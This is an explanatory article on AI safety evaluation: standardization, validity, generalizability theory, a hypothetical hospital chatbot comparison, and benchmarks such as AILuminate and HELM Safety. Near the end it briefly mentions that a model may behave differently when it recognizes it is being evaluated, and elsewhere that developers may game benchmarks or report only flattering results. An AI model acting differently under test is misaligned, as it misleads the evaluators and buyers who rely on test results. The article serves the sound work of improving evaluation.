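# Standardized and Context-Specific AI Safety Evaluation: Comparability, Validity and Gaming

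## What makes a safety test standardized, comparable or valid

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause harm, or how often it does. Evaluators give the system questions, tasks or attacks, then record and score its responses. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers look at the results before they release a model, and hospitals, banks and public agencies look at them before they buy one. Lawmakers use the results too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues note in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

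There are two main ways to build a safety test. In a standardized evaluation, evaluators give every model the same items under the same conditions and score all the answers by the same rule, so that they can compare the results. A context-specific evaluation starts from one deployment, with its users, tasks, tools and possible harms, and aims to predict what will happen there. A third approach sets common rules of evidence (what testers must specify, document and justify) but lets the tests vary. Most of the concepts in this debate come from educational and psychological testing, where people have argued over them for about a century.

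### Testing a model and testing a system

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A deployed system adds instructions from the operator, documents to search, filters, tools, and often a person who reads the output before anyone acts on it. The same model can be part of hundreds of systems that behave quite differently.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws a related distinction between model safety evaluations, which examine only a model's outputs, such as its answers to biology questions, and contextual safety evaluations, which examine what access to the model changes in the world. One type of contextual evaluation is the uplift study, which compares how far participants get on a task with and without the model. CSET's contextual category is wider than context-specific evaluation as defined above, since an uplift study of would-be attackers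 need not concern any particular deployment. Both of CSET's categories rely on proxies, because researchers do not carry out real biological attacks to test whether a model helps.

A hypothetical hospital wants a chatbot for its patient-advice line, where patients write in about symptoms, medicines and recovery after surgery. It has shortlisted two products, A and B. In published results from the same public benchmark of 2,000 medical questions, clinicians judged 94% of A's answers safe and 91% of B's. Nobody has tested either product at the hospital. Should the hospital conclude that A is the safer choice?

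### The four parts of standardization

The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines standardization in test administration as keeping a consistent environment and following detailed rules, so that conditions are the same for all test takers on every occasion. Administration is one of four things that a test designer can fix or vary separately.

| Part | What it covers in an AI test | Fixed | Varied, with the other parts held constant |
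|---|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions, tasks or attacks | Both chatbots get the same 2,000 questions | Each chatbot gets a fresh draw of 2,000 from a larger pool |
| Administration | Instructions, tools, settings, number of attempts | Both run with no added instructions | Each runs with the instructions its developer recommends |
| Scoring | Who or what marks the answers, and by what rule | One panel of clinicians, one marking guide | Each hospital's clinicians mark the same answers by local rules |
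| Reporting | How marks become a published figure | One average per chatbot | A separate rate for each type of question |

School testing has precedents for relaxing one part of standardization at a time. In an adaptive test, each question depends on the pupil's earlier answers, so two pupils may see few of the same questions, but the rules for administration and scoring are the same for both. Giving extra time to a pupil with a disability changes the administration. NCME calls such a change an accommodation if it does not alter the construct, the property the test is meant to measure, and expects the scores to remain comparable. A change that alters the construct is called a modification, and the scores no longer mean the same thing.

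Reporting can greatly change a failure rate even when the items, administration and scoring are identical. Suppose that evaluators put each harmful request to a chatbot fifty times, and that the chatbot has a 2% chance of complying on each try. An evaluator who counts tries will report a failure rate of 2%, while one who counts the requests the chatbot complied with at least once will report 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, if the tries are independent.

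Tests are standardized to make scores comparable. Comparability is the degree to which a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the systems and not between the tests. Standardization helps but does not guarantee it. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) mentions a mathematics problem about the weight of snow on a roof. The problem is biased for comparing pupils in Colorado and Florida, even if the wording is identical, because pupils in Florida have to cope with an unfamiliar setting as well as the mathematics.

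In red teaming, people or programs attack an AI system to make it misbehave, and the results are usually summarized as the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest either on rates that aren't comparable or on rates that measure the intended property poorly. Human testers make comparison harder still, because nobody can standardize them. CSET cites a 2024 RAND Corporation study of planning for biological attacks, in which differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model was. Two such studies with different participants could easily produce different results for the same model.

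### Validity as a property of an interpretation

Scores can be perfectly comparable and still measure the wrong thing. Validity concerns whether they measure the right thing, and testing theorists have changed their view of what validity is a property of.

The older practice was to correlate a test with an outside criterion, such as later job performance, and to call the test valid if the correlation was high. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases in which no adequate criterion exists. Its example is a proposed test of proneness to anxiety. The test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. No single figure is decisive, but together they support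 the interpretation, because a theory of anxiety would predict the high correlations and would not predict a correlation with class or career aims. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the experiment, and the investigator has to decide which to doubt.

"Resistance to harmful requests" and "safe medical advice" are constructs, like anxiety, so there is no definitive measurement to check a benchmark against. Cronbach and Meehl's conclusion applies here too: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test may support one inference but not another.

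In 1955 construct validity was one of four types of validity, alongside predictive, concurrent and content validity. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later argued that these are sources of evidence for a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. He included the consequences of using a test in that judgement, so an employer who screens applicants with a reading test has to defend the screening as well as the claim that the test measures reading.

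Most of this view passed into the testing profession's main reference document, the *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014), which NCME publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for the proposed uses of a test. The 2014 edition is the latest, and a joint committee is revising it. AERA and NCME arranged three sessions to gather members' comments on the revision, including one on the foundations that is listed in the programme of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

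Shepard traces the emphasis on use partly to the courts. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used an intelligence test to choose employees for better jobs. The test had a discriminatory effect on Black workers. It may well have been a sound measure of intelligence, but the company had no evidence that scores were related to performance in the jobs it was used to fill. The court wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

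Some researchers reject this broad definition. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified, and that this has held back both theory and practice. Denny Borsboom and colleagues go further and call a test valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Shepard replies that judges, teachers and parents take "valid" to mean "adequate for its purpose", so a narrower technical meaning would mislead them. The dispute matters less to a buyer than it might seem, because under Cizek's scheme the hospital would still need a separate justification for using the benchmark to pick a chatbot. The broad definition does have the practical advantage that nobody can call a benchmark "valid" before justifying its use.

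### Kane's chain at the hospital

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) turned the theory into a procedure. The evaluator lists every claim needed to get from a test taker's answers to the decision someone wants to make, then checks the evidence for each. Kane discusses four kinds of inference, which he calls scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules.

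Scoring turns A's written answers into the figure of 94%. That figure depends on the clinicians marking consistently and on their guide counting the right things as safe. Suppose the guide accepts "see your family doctor this week" as a safe reply to a question about a swollen calf. The hospital's protocol would require a same-day assessment for someone who went home two days ago after a hip operation, because they may have a blood clot. Some answers marked safe would therefore be unsafe under the hospital's rules, so the change of context damages the first link, scoring, before any patient has written in.

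Generalization is the inference from this sample of 2,000 questions to all the questions that the benchmark's makers might have written in the same way. If the two sets of answers are independent, the three-point gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points and a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 4.6 points. This link holds, and moving to the hospital does not weaken it, because the inference is only about questions like those in the benchmark. Adding more questions of the same kind would strengthen this link but not the others.

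The argument fails most seriously at extrapolation, the step from benchmark questions to the messages that patients send. The benchmark questions in this example are complete, grammatical and self-contained. A patient might write "still hurts, took 2 more" without naming the drug. Another might write in a second language on behalf of a child and misunderstand the chatbot's follow-up question. The hospital would also change the product that the clinicians marked by adding its own instructions, a rule for handing the conversation to a nurse, and perhaps access to patient records. It has no evidence about how A or B behaves under those conditions.

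A hospital that correctly forecast both error rates would still have to decide which rates were acceptable. A chatbot that sent every caller to the emergency department would seldom give unsafe advice, but it would overwhelm the department. A hospital where a nurse checks each reply before sending it can accept an error rate that would be too dangerous if replies went straight to patients. Salaudeen and colleagues argue more generally that a claim can be invalid even when the property is measured perfectly, if the threshold does not suit the context or the consequences of a mistake. No public benchmark could supply that threshold, because it depends on the hospital's staffing, the alternatives to the chatbot and how much risk the hospital will accept.

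### External and ecological validity

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test conditions. Salaudeen and colleagues say the threats to it include unrepresentative samples, unrealistic testing conditions and performance that shifts over time. They suggest checking for these with stress tests, trials that compare versions in use, and separate results for different groups.

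Ecological validity, in its common present-day sense, is the degree to which test conditions resemble the setting of use and the results carry over to it. A test can meet one of these conditions without the other. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about, even though the test does not resemble the job. Conversely, a hospital could build a convincing imitation of its advice line, with actors as the callers, and learn little, because actors with a script describe their symptoms more clearly than frightened people do.

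The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the mid-twentieth century with a narrower meaning, the strength of the correlation between a cue that a person can perceive and a hidden fact in that person's environment. In his sense, the ecological validity of the words "chest pain" as a sign of a heart attack is a correlation among the people who contact this hospital, and it would differ at a sports clinic. Brunswik used a different term, "representative design", for sampling test situations from the environment that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Later psychologists applied "ecological validity" to experiments that look like real life. Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, protested that they were loosely applying the name of one idea to the other.

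The later usage is now standard, and there is little point in resisting it, but Hammond's complaint has merit. A tester who is told only that a test should resemble real life doesn't know which situations to include, because real life includes settings as different as a sports clinic and a cancer ward. Brunswik's approach requires the tester to specify which situations count and then sample from them.

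### Choosing a context means choosing a population

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) makes the same demand in statistical terms. It proposes defining every measurement task as finding the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The hospital would measure the rate (amount) of unsafe advice (concept) in chatbot replies (instances) to messages from its patients (population). The benchmark also measures the rate of a similar concept, but in a different population. The amount, concept, instances and population each need a precise definition and then a procedure for applying it, and a mistake can enter at any of the four.

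The template shows where standardized and context-specific tests differ. Choosing a context mostly means choosing a population. To see how much this can matter, suppose that medical messages are either complete or vague, and that each chatbot has a fixed rate of safe replies to each kind.

| | Complete messages | Vague messages | Benchmark mix (80% complete) | Hospital mix (30% complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
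| Chatbot A | 98% | 78% | 94% | 84% |
| Chatbot B | 92% | 87% | 91% | 88.5% |

If *w* is the share of complete messages, A's lead over B in percentage points is 6*w* − 9(1 − *w*), or 15*w* − 9. A is ahead when more than 60% of messages are complete, and B is ahead below that. The hospital would still buy the worse product for its patients, even though the published scores are accurate and both chatbots took the same test.

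The hospital can recalculate the average for its own mix of messages only if the benchmark's publishers report a rate for each kind of message, which is one reason to treat reporting as part of standardization. The recalculation assumes that A's 78% on vague messages stays at 78% once the hospital has added its instructions and patient records. It also requires the hospital to know its mix, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why that is difficult before a system is deployed. There are no conversations to sample, and logs from another chatbot are a poor substitute because what people type depends on what the system has just told them. Testers increasingly simulate users instead, but then they have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

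Choosing between typical and hostile use also determines which population of conversations is tested. A developer who wants to build defences should study adversarial conversations, while a hospital that wants to know what an ordinary patient will encounter should study ordinary ones. Chouldechova and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that anyone who uses a red-teaming failure rate to estimate failures in everyday use will vastly overestimate the problem. Wallach and colleagues argue more generally that evidence of an instrument's validity in one context does not automatically transfer to another, so testers must examine its validity again in each new context.

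### Matching the claim to the evidence

That rule is demanding, and Salaudeen and colleagues look for a way to use existing tests that may not meet it. In their framework, an evaluator first asks whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which cannot. The evaluator then compares that criterion or construct with what the test measured. The further apart the two are, the more evidence the claim needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a version of the framework for policymakers, reduces it to three questions: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match?

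The hospital's benchmark result could serve as support for at least three claims.

| Claim | Object of the claim | Main evidence needed | Does the hospital have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers more questions of the benchmark's kind safely than B does | The criterion that the clinicians measured | The questions cover the subject they are supposed to cover | Largely |
| A will give this hospital's patients fewer unsafe replies | A different criterion | Benchmark scores predict error rates on advice lines like this one | No |
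| A is the safer chatbot in medical matters | A construct | Scores agree with other measures of medical safety and do not merely track something else, such as fluent writing | No |

Wallach and colleagues would have an evaluator start by defining the concept, then build or choose an instrument to fit it. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow the evaluator to start with the available evidence and narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. They allow this because nobody can make a tailored evaluation for every claim, and there are already more benchmarks than people can keep track of. This approach makes a good deal of published testing useful, but it does not help the hospital much, because the narrowed claim is the first one in the table and the hospital needs the second.

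To support the second claim, the hospital could run its own trial, which would produce what NCME calls local evidence. Or it could use results from other hospitals, arguing that they are similar enough for those results to apply. Testing specialists call this validity generalization, and it only works if somebody has checked how similar the settings are.

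## When one test can serve many uses

A result from one hospital is useful at another only if the chatbots rank in roughly the same order at both. Generalizability theory offers a way to measure how far that holds. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), a book about testing people. They observed that people who use a test score rarely care about the particular questions, examiner or day, because other questions or another day would have served as well. In a passage quoted in Shavelson and Webb's review *Generalizability Theory* (1981), they wrote that the ideal basis for a decision would be something like "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". They called this average the universe score. Reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement would give the same result, then depends on how accurately the observed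 score estimates the universe score.

For an AI model, the acceptable observations are its answers in every deployment the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. Someone has to choose these deployments before any calculation can start.

### The parts of a score

The simplest version that covers both models and contexts treats a score as the sum of five terms:

score = overall mean + model effect + context effect + model-by-context interaction + error

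The results for the hospital's two shortlisted chatbots give values for the first four terms, if complete and vague messages count as two contexts of equal weight. A replied safely to 98% of complete messages and 78% of vague ones, and B to 92% and 87%. The overall mean is 88.75%. A averages 88% and B 89.5%, so the model effects are −0.75 and +0.75 points. Complete messages are easier than vague ones, which gives context effects of +6.25 and −6.25 points. The overall mean, model effect and context effect add up to 94.25% for A on complete messages, but the actual rate is 98%. The extra 3.75 points are the interaction, the amount by which A does better on complete messages than its general level and the ease of those messages would suggest. The interaction is five times the size of the model effect, which is why the better choice depended on the mix of messages. Error covers everything else,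 such as which messages the testers happened to draw, variation in a chatbot's replies from run to run, and marking mistakes.

Across many models and contexts, the variance of each term (the average squared distance from its mean) shows how much that term matters. If the evaluator tests every model in the same contexts, the context effect doesn't change their ranking, because an easy context raises all the scores equally. But it matters to a hospital that wants to know whether A's rate of unsafe replies is below some limit. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives an example in which two raters mark three essays by each writer. Reliability is 0.74 for ranking the writers but 0.68 for judging their level, because topic difficulty and rater strictness are sources of error only when judging level.

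### Why extra questions stop helping

The generalizability coefficient runs from 0 to 1. It gives the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from lasting differences between the models, and its square root is the correlation between observed scores and universe scores. For ranking models across contexts, the formula is:

coefficient = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of contexts + error variance / total measurements)

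Suppose each measurement is a batch of questions, and the model variance is 4, the interaction variance 12 and the error variance 4. If the scores are percentages, the models' general levels have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a model's result in any one context typically differs by about 3.5 points from what its general level would predict.

| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
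| One context, one batch | 4 / (4 + 12 + 4) | 0.20 |
| One context, ten batches | 4 / (4 + 12 + 0.4) | 0.24 |
| One context, unlimited batches | 4 / (4 + 12) | 0.25 |
| Ten contexts, one batch in each | 4 / (4 + 1.2 + 0.4) | 0.71 |
| Sixteen contexts, one batch in each | 4 / (4 + 0.75 + 0.25) | 0.80 |

Extra questions reduce only the error term, so an evaluator who runs ten batches of them in one context gains almost nothing from the last nine. Those nine batches would add a great deal if they were spread across other contexts.

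*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found this ceiling in public leaderboards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The study looked most closely at one part of the context, the scaffold, which is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. Across 22 benchmarks, adding unlimited similar tasks without adding scaffolds would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. The study projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These benchmarks measure ability, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety benchmarks.

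Whether the interaction counts as error depends on the claim being made. A buyer who cares only about the tested context wants the score to include the interaction. For that buyer the coefficient is (4 + 12) / (4 + 12 + 4), or 0.80, from the same single batch that gave 0.20 for a ranking across contexts. Brennan's essay example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 for an investigator interested only in the three topics tested, but that investigator can't conclude anything about other topics. In the leaderboard data, Hardy and colleagues obtained coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular pairings of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves.

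Good test design can shrink the interaction. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. Judges differ in which systems they favour, and with only one judge, adding questions does not average out this interaction. When judges gave each answer a mark out of five, the ceiling for questions from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, was 0.60 with a pool of nine judges and about 0.80 with only the six current models in that pool. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.99 in a comparison of 11 systems. In this format, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but evaluators can correct for that by showing each pair in both orders.

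### A choice between two tests for one setting

Most buyers have one setting in mind. Suppose the true differences between models in that setting have a variance of 16, the sum of a model variance of 4 and an interaction variance of 12. The buyer can use a standardized test run in another context, with an error variance of 4, or a smaller context-specific test, with an error variance of 16. If error variance is inversely proportional to the number of questions, the context-specific test has a quarter as many questions as the standardized one.

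The outcome depends on *c*, the part of the variance of 16 that is common to all contexts. A model that is safer than its rivals in one context because of this common part is safer by the same amount in the others. If the true differences in the other context also have variance 16, the standardized score has a correlation of *c* / √(16 × 20) with true safety in the buyer's setting. The context-specific test has a correlation of √(16 / 32), or 0.71, regardless of *c*.

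| Variance common to all contexts (of 16) | Standardized test | Context-specific test | Best weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 12.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The two tests are equally accurate when about 12.65 of the 16, or 79%, is common. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.78 means the test picks the safer of two randomly chosen models 79% of the time. The context-specific test does so 75% of the time. With only 4 in common, the standardized test is right 57% of the time, little better than chance.

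More generally, let *V* be the variance of the true differences, and *S* and *T* the error variances of the standardized and context-specific tests. The standardized test is the better guide if *c* / *V* is greater than √((*V* + *S*) / (*V* + *T*)). Even with no error, it would need 11.3 of the 16 to be common. If the two tests had equal error, the standardized test could at best match the context-specific one. Its only advantage in this comparison is its size, so a buyer who can run an equally large context-specific test should prefer that. A buyer who has both results should normally combine them, although the standardized result adds almost nothing when little is common to all contexts.

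These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real AI system. They also rest on several assumptions:

- The contexts are a random sample from a population that the evaluator has defined.
- Model effects, context effects, interactions and errors are uncorrelated with one another.
- The interaction and error variances are the same from one context to the next, apart from the stated difference between the two tests.
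- Both tests measure the same construct, and their errors are independent.
- The evaluator knows the variances, and they apply to the models under consideration.

The variances are hard to estimate. Shavelson and Webb call the estimates the "Achilles heel" of the theory because they are unstable in samples of the usual size, and the variance of the universe scores tends to be less stable than the error variances. For a composite of four AI safety benchmarks, Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, estimated a coefficient of 0.25 with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Finding out whether a standardized test could replace context-specific ones also requires testing many models in many contexts, which is the same work the standardized test is supposed to make unnecessary. A single hospital would never do this, but it might be worthwhile for a group of hospitals or a regulator.

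The variances also depend on which models are in the sample. A test that separates weak models from strong ones may not separate the strong ones from each other. When Anand restricted the analysis to ten leading models, differences between models fell to 1.9–4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four sets of questions. For a buyer choosing from a shortlist of good products, a coefficient from a broad leaderboard will therefore probably overstate how well the test separates them.

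### Hands-on tasks in schools

Schools faced a version of this problem in the early 1990s, when several American states were trying out practical tasks alongside or in place of multiple-choice questions. Many people worried that markers would disagree. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) used generalizability theory to identify the sources of variation in scores. In its science study, fifth- and sixth-grade pupils tested which of three paper towels absorbed the most water, used bulbs, batteries and wires to work out what was inside sealed boxes, and ran experiments to find out which surroundings sow bugs prefer. The paper compared the results with those from a mathematics study, a California state science assessment and two military studies of job performance.

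| Study | Share of variance from the interaction of person and task | Coefficient with one task and one marker | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The choice of marker had very little effect on scores, and the researchers concluded that one well-trained marker might be enough. But a pupil who did well on the paper towels task often did badly on another. Making the tasks more alike did not solve this problem, since pupils' relative performance changed even between the six sealed boxes. Some reformers argued that the tasks weren't parallel enough. Shavelson and colleagues replied that more uniform tasks might represent the subject less well. Narrowing an AI test until its scores become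 stable carries the same risk.

In a small part of the science study, 26 pupils did two of the tasks in May and again in October. The interaction of pupil and task accounted for 32% of the variance, and the combination of pupil, task and occasion accounted for a further 59%. For example, a pupil might do better on one task in May and on the other in October. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* takes up the objection, raised by Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel in 1997, that most such studies give each task only once and so can't separate a pupil's lasting strengths on particular tasks from changes between days. Some of the large percentages in the table may therefore reflect inconsistency rather than specialization.

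The distinction matters for AI because context-specific testing is worthwhile only if a model's strengths in a context last. Evaluators can check this more easily than schools can, by running the same task many times, but they have to make sure that each repeat is newly generated. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeat judgements were at first stored copies of earlier replies, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

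The school results show that the interaction can be the main source of error even within a single subject, and that people may overlook it while worrying about the markers. They don't measure how large the interaction is for AI deployments.

### Mixed models for benchmark results

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied related methods to AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained. Both usually appear as the same percentage, but generalized accuracy is less certain because the choice of questions adds to the error. Two models can therefore differ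 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

They recommend generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. Such a model estimates the probability of a correct answer from the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the questions as random draws from a larger supply. These models suit answers that are either right or wrong. The five-term sum above treats scores as ordinary numbers with a constant error variance, which works badly when nearly all answers are safe or nearly all are unsafe.

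Keller and colleagues applied the method to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals than simpler calculations but required more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently from one attempt to the next, but their success varied more between table problems than between arguments. An evaluator who saw only the two averages would miss this, and might waste money on repeat runs of the table problems when new problems would be more informative.

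For a hospital, generalized accuracy covers only the generalization step in Kane's chain, which in the worked example is the move from 0.20 towards 0.25. A mixed model can also include contexts, but no statistical model can estimate an interaction from data collected in only one context. Hardy and colleagues could fit terms for scaffolds and benchmarks only because the leaderboards had results for the same models under several of each.

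### Where the formula does not apply

The coefficient describes how well a test ranks models by their average score, which may be the wrong measure for safety. A model that is slightly safer than its rivals in nine contexts and disastrous in the tenth can still have the best average. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a few strong deviations may change the whole verdict on a model's safety. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a chatbot gives lethal advice once in 10,000 replies, a test of 2,000 questions has about an 82% chance of missing it entirely, and a 95% chance of catching it at least once would take roughly 30,000 questions. Weighting failures by severity makes the average better reflect disastrous ones, but it also makes missing rare failures a bigger problem, because the result then depends on whether one or two terrible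 answers happened to turn up. The money is better spent on a targeted search for the worst failures than on a more reliable average.

The assumption that contexts are a random sample is also doubtful, because evaluators usually test where they have access, data and willing partners. If those are all large urban hospitals, the estimated interaction is a poor guide to a rural clinic, and ten such hospitals provide less information than the ten randomly sampled contexts the formula assumes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a pilot study that varies the conditions that will vary in deployment, but treats the resulting advice as a diagnosis, not a rule, because it depends on which prompts and judges the pilot included. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing generative AI, is more cautious. It reports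 how the results change with the choice of instrument, and reserves generalizability theory for cases where someone can define and defend the full set of acceptable conditions. That caution is reasonable for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses, but for hospital advice lines it should be possible to draw up a list and sample from it.

Finally, the formula assumes that neither the developer nor the model reacts to the test. A developer that trains a model on questions like a well-known test's may raise its score without making it safer anywhere else. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes an evaluation, which *ASSERT* lists as one reason a measured rate can change. Either reaction reduces the variance that the test shares with real settings. An estimate that 14 of the 16 was common might be correct when researchers made it but badly out of date a year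 after the test became important.

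## The case for the same test for every model

For a buyer with one setting in mind, a context-specific test is at least as good a guide as a standardized test of the same size. But many people who rely on safety results don't have one setting in mind. A regulator may have to decide which of thirty models need closer scrutiny. A researcher may want to know whether models in general became safer between 2024 and 2026. Neither can find out from a test designed for one hospital's advice line.

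Companies that build products on other firms' models have a similar problem. In December 2024 MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, released a safety test called AILuminate. MLCommons president Peter Mattson said the test was needed because companies were putting AI into more and more of their products, "but they have no standardized way of evaluating product safety" (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024).

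### What developers reported in 2024

A month earlier, in *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University had described the same gap in reports on the models themselves. They called public reporting of standardized safety results "vital for understanding the risks of language models". Developers already published fairly standardized capability results, but each reported its own small selection of safety results. Kaiyom and colleagues cited a review by Röttger and colleagues, who counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. Outside testing did not fill the gap, because the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them, and the public could not check the evaluations that private groups had run for Anthropic and OpenAI.

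Kaiyom and colleagues picked five benchmarks and looked for published results from 24 prominent models. The smallest benchmark had 100 plainly harmful requests and the largest had 58,492 questions about social bias. Another, XSTest, mixed safe prompts with unsafe ones, so a model could not do well by refusing everything. Of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, only 17 had a full, current result. Nine had a result for an earlier version of the model, and 94 had nothing. Thirteen models had no results on any of the five benchmarks, including GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1. XSTest had current results for five models, more than any other benchmark, but four of those models came from Anthropic. HELM Safety then ran all 24 models on all five benchmarks and published the scores.

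Those models are long out of date, and the counts don't describe reporting in late 2026. There are now common tests with published results for leading models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes AILuminate ratings for several of those models. But submission is still voluntary in the US government's new testing programme, and would be voluntary at first under the main proposal for an industry testing body.

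### Who chooses the test

Patchy reporting matters more if developers run many tests and publish only the flattering results than if the gaps are random. Suppose a model's scores on equally difficult benchmarks vary independently around its general level, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A developer that runs three benchmarks and publishes only the best result will overstate its model's safety by 3.0 points on average, while one that runs twelve will overstate it by 5.7 points. The second developer's model will therefore appear almost three points safer on average when the two are equally safe, and readers cannot correct for this unless they know how many tests each developer ran. Kaiyom and colleagues did not show that any developer had done this, though their table shows that developers had plenty of opportunity to do so.

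A common test removes developers' freedom to choose their own tests, although someone still has to choose the common one. It also makes trends easier to follow. If a developer reports a failure rate of 3% on one benchmark in 2025 and 1% on another in 2026, the change of benchmark may account for the whole improvement.

Cost is probably the most practical argument for a shared test. The standardized test's advantage in the earlier comparison was its size, but large tests are expensive to build and to fix. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the people who built AILuminate's predecessor found problems that could have given users a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the new version. No hospital could assemble such a team to choose a chatbot. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* extends the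 argument to the criteria behind the tests. It describes Appia, an effort to write shared specifications for assessors, which OpenAI expects to produce "clearer and more reusable evidence" when different organizations build the model, the infrastructure and the application.

Equal treatment is also easier to defend. A regulator that imposes extra duties on one developer and not on another will have trouble justifying the difference if the two took different tests. However, giving everyone the same test answers a complaint about favouritism, but not a complaint that the test is irrelevant. The company in *Griggs* lost even though its workers had all faced the same test.

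### AILuminate step by step

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a test for general-purpose chatbots. The test begins with a written standard that defines 12 categories of hazard and gives guidelines for deciding when a reply counts as a violation. The categories are violent crime, nonviolent crime, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons that kill indiscriminately, self-harm and suicide, hate, sexual content, defamation, breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, and specialized advice on elections, money, health or the law. Some of these hazards depend on the situation. For example, a reply about medication that would be reckless from a general-purpose chatbot may be what a hospital wants from its advice line.

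The next step is to send the prompts. There are 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Developers can use the public set to find weaknesses, but it doesn't count towards the official grade. Each prompt is a single message and the chatbot replies once, so the test doesn't cover a conversation that drifts towards self-harm over twenty messages. Ghosh and colleagues list hazards of this kind among the test's limits.

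An ensemble of judge models then decides which replies violate the standard. MLCommons uses models it trained for this task, and people rate a small percentage of the replies to check the ensemble's accuracy. Using several judges helps only when they make different mistakes.

Finally, the share of replies that violate the standard becomes a grade of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the grades are generally relative to two reference systems, both fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the prompts are unusually provocative, the reference systems will also violate the standard more often, so a model is less likely to get a poor grade merely because the prompts were hard. But "Good" then describes how a model compares with the reference systems, which may not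 be safe enough for a particular use. If MLCommons switched to safer reference systems, a model could drop a grade even if its replies stayed the same.

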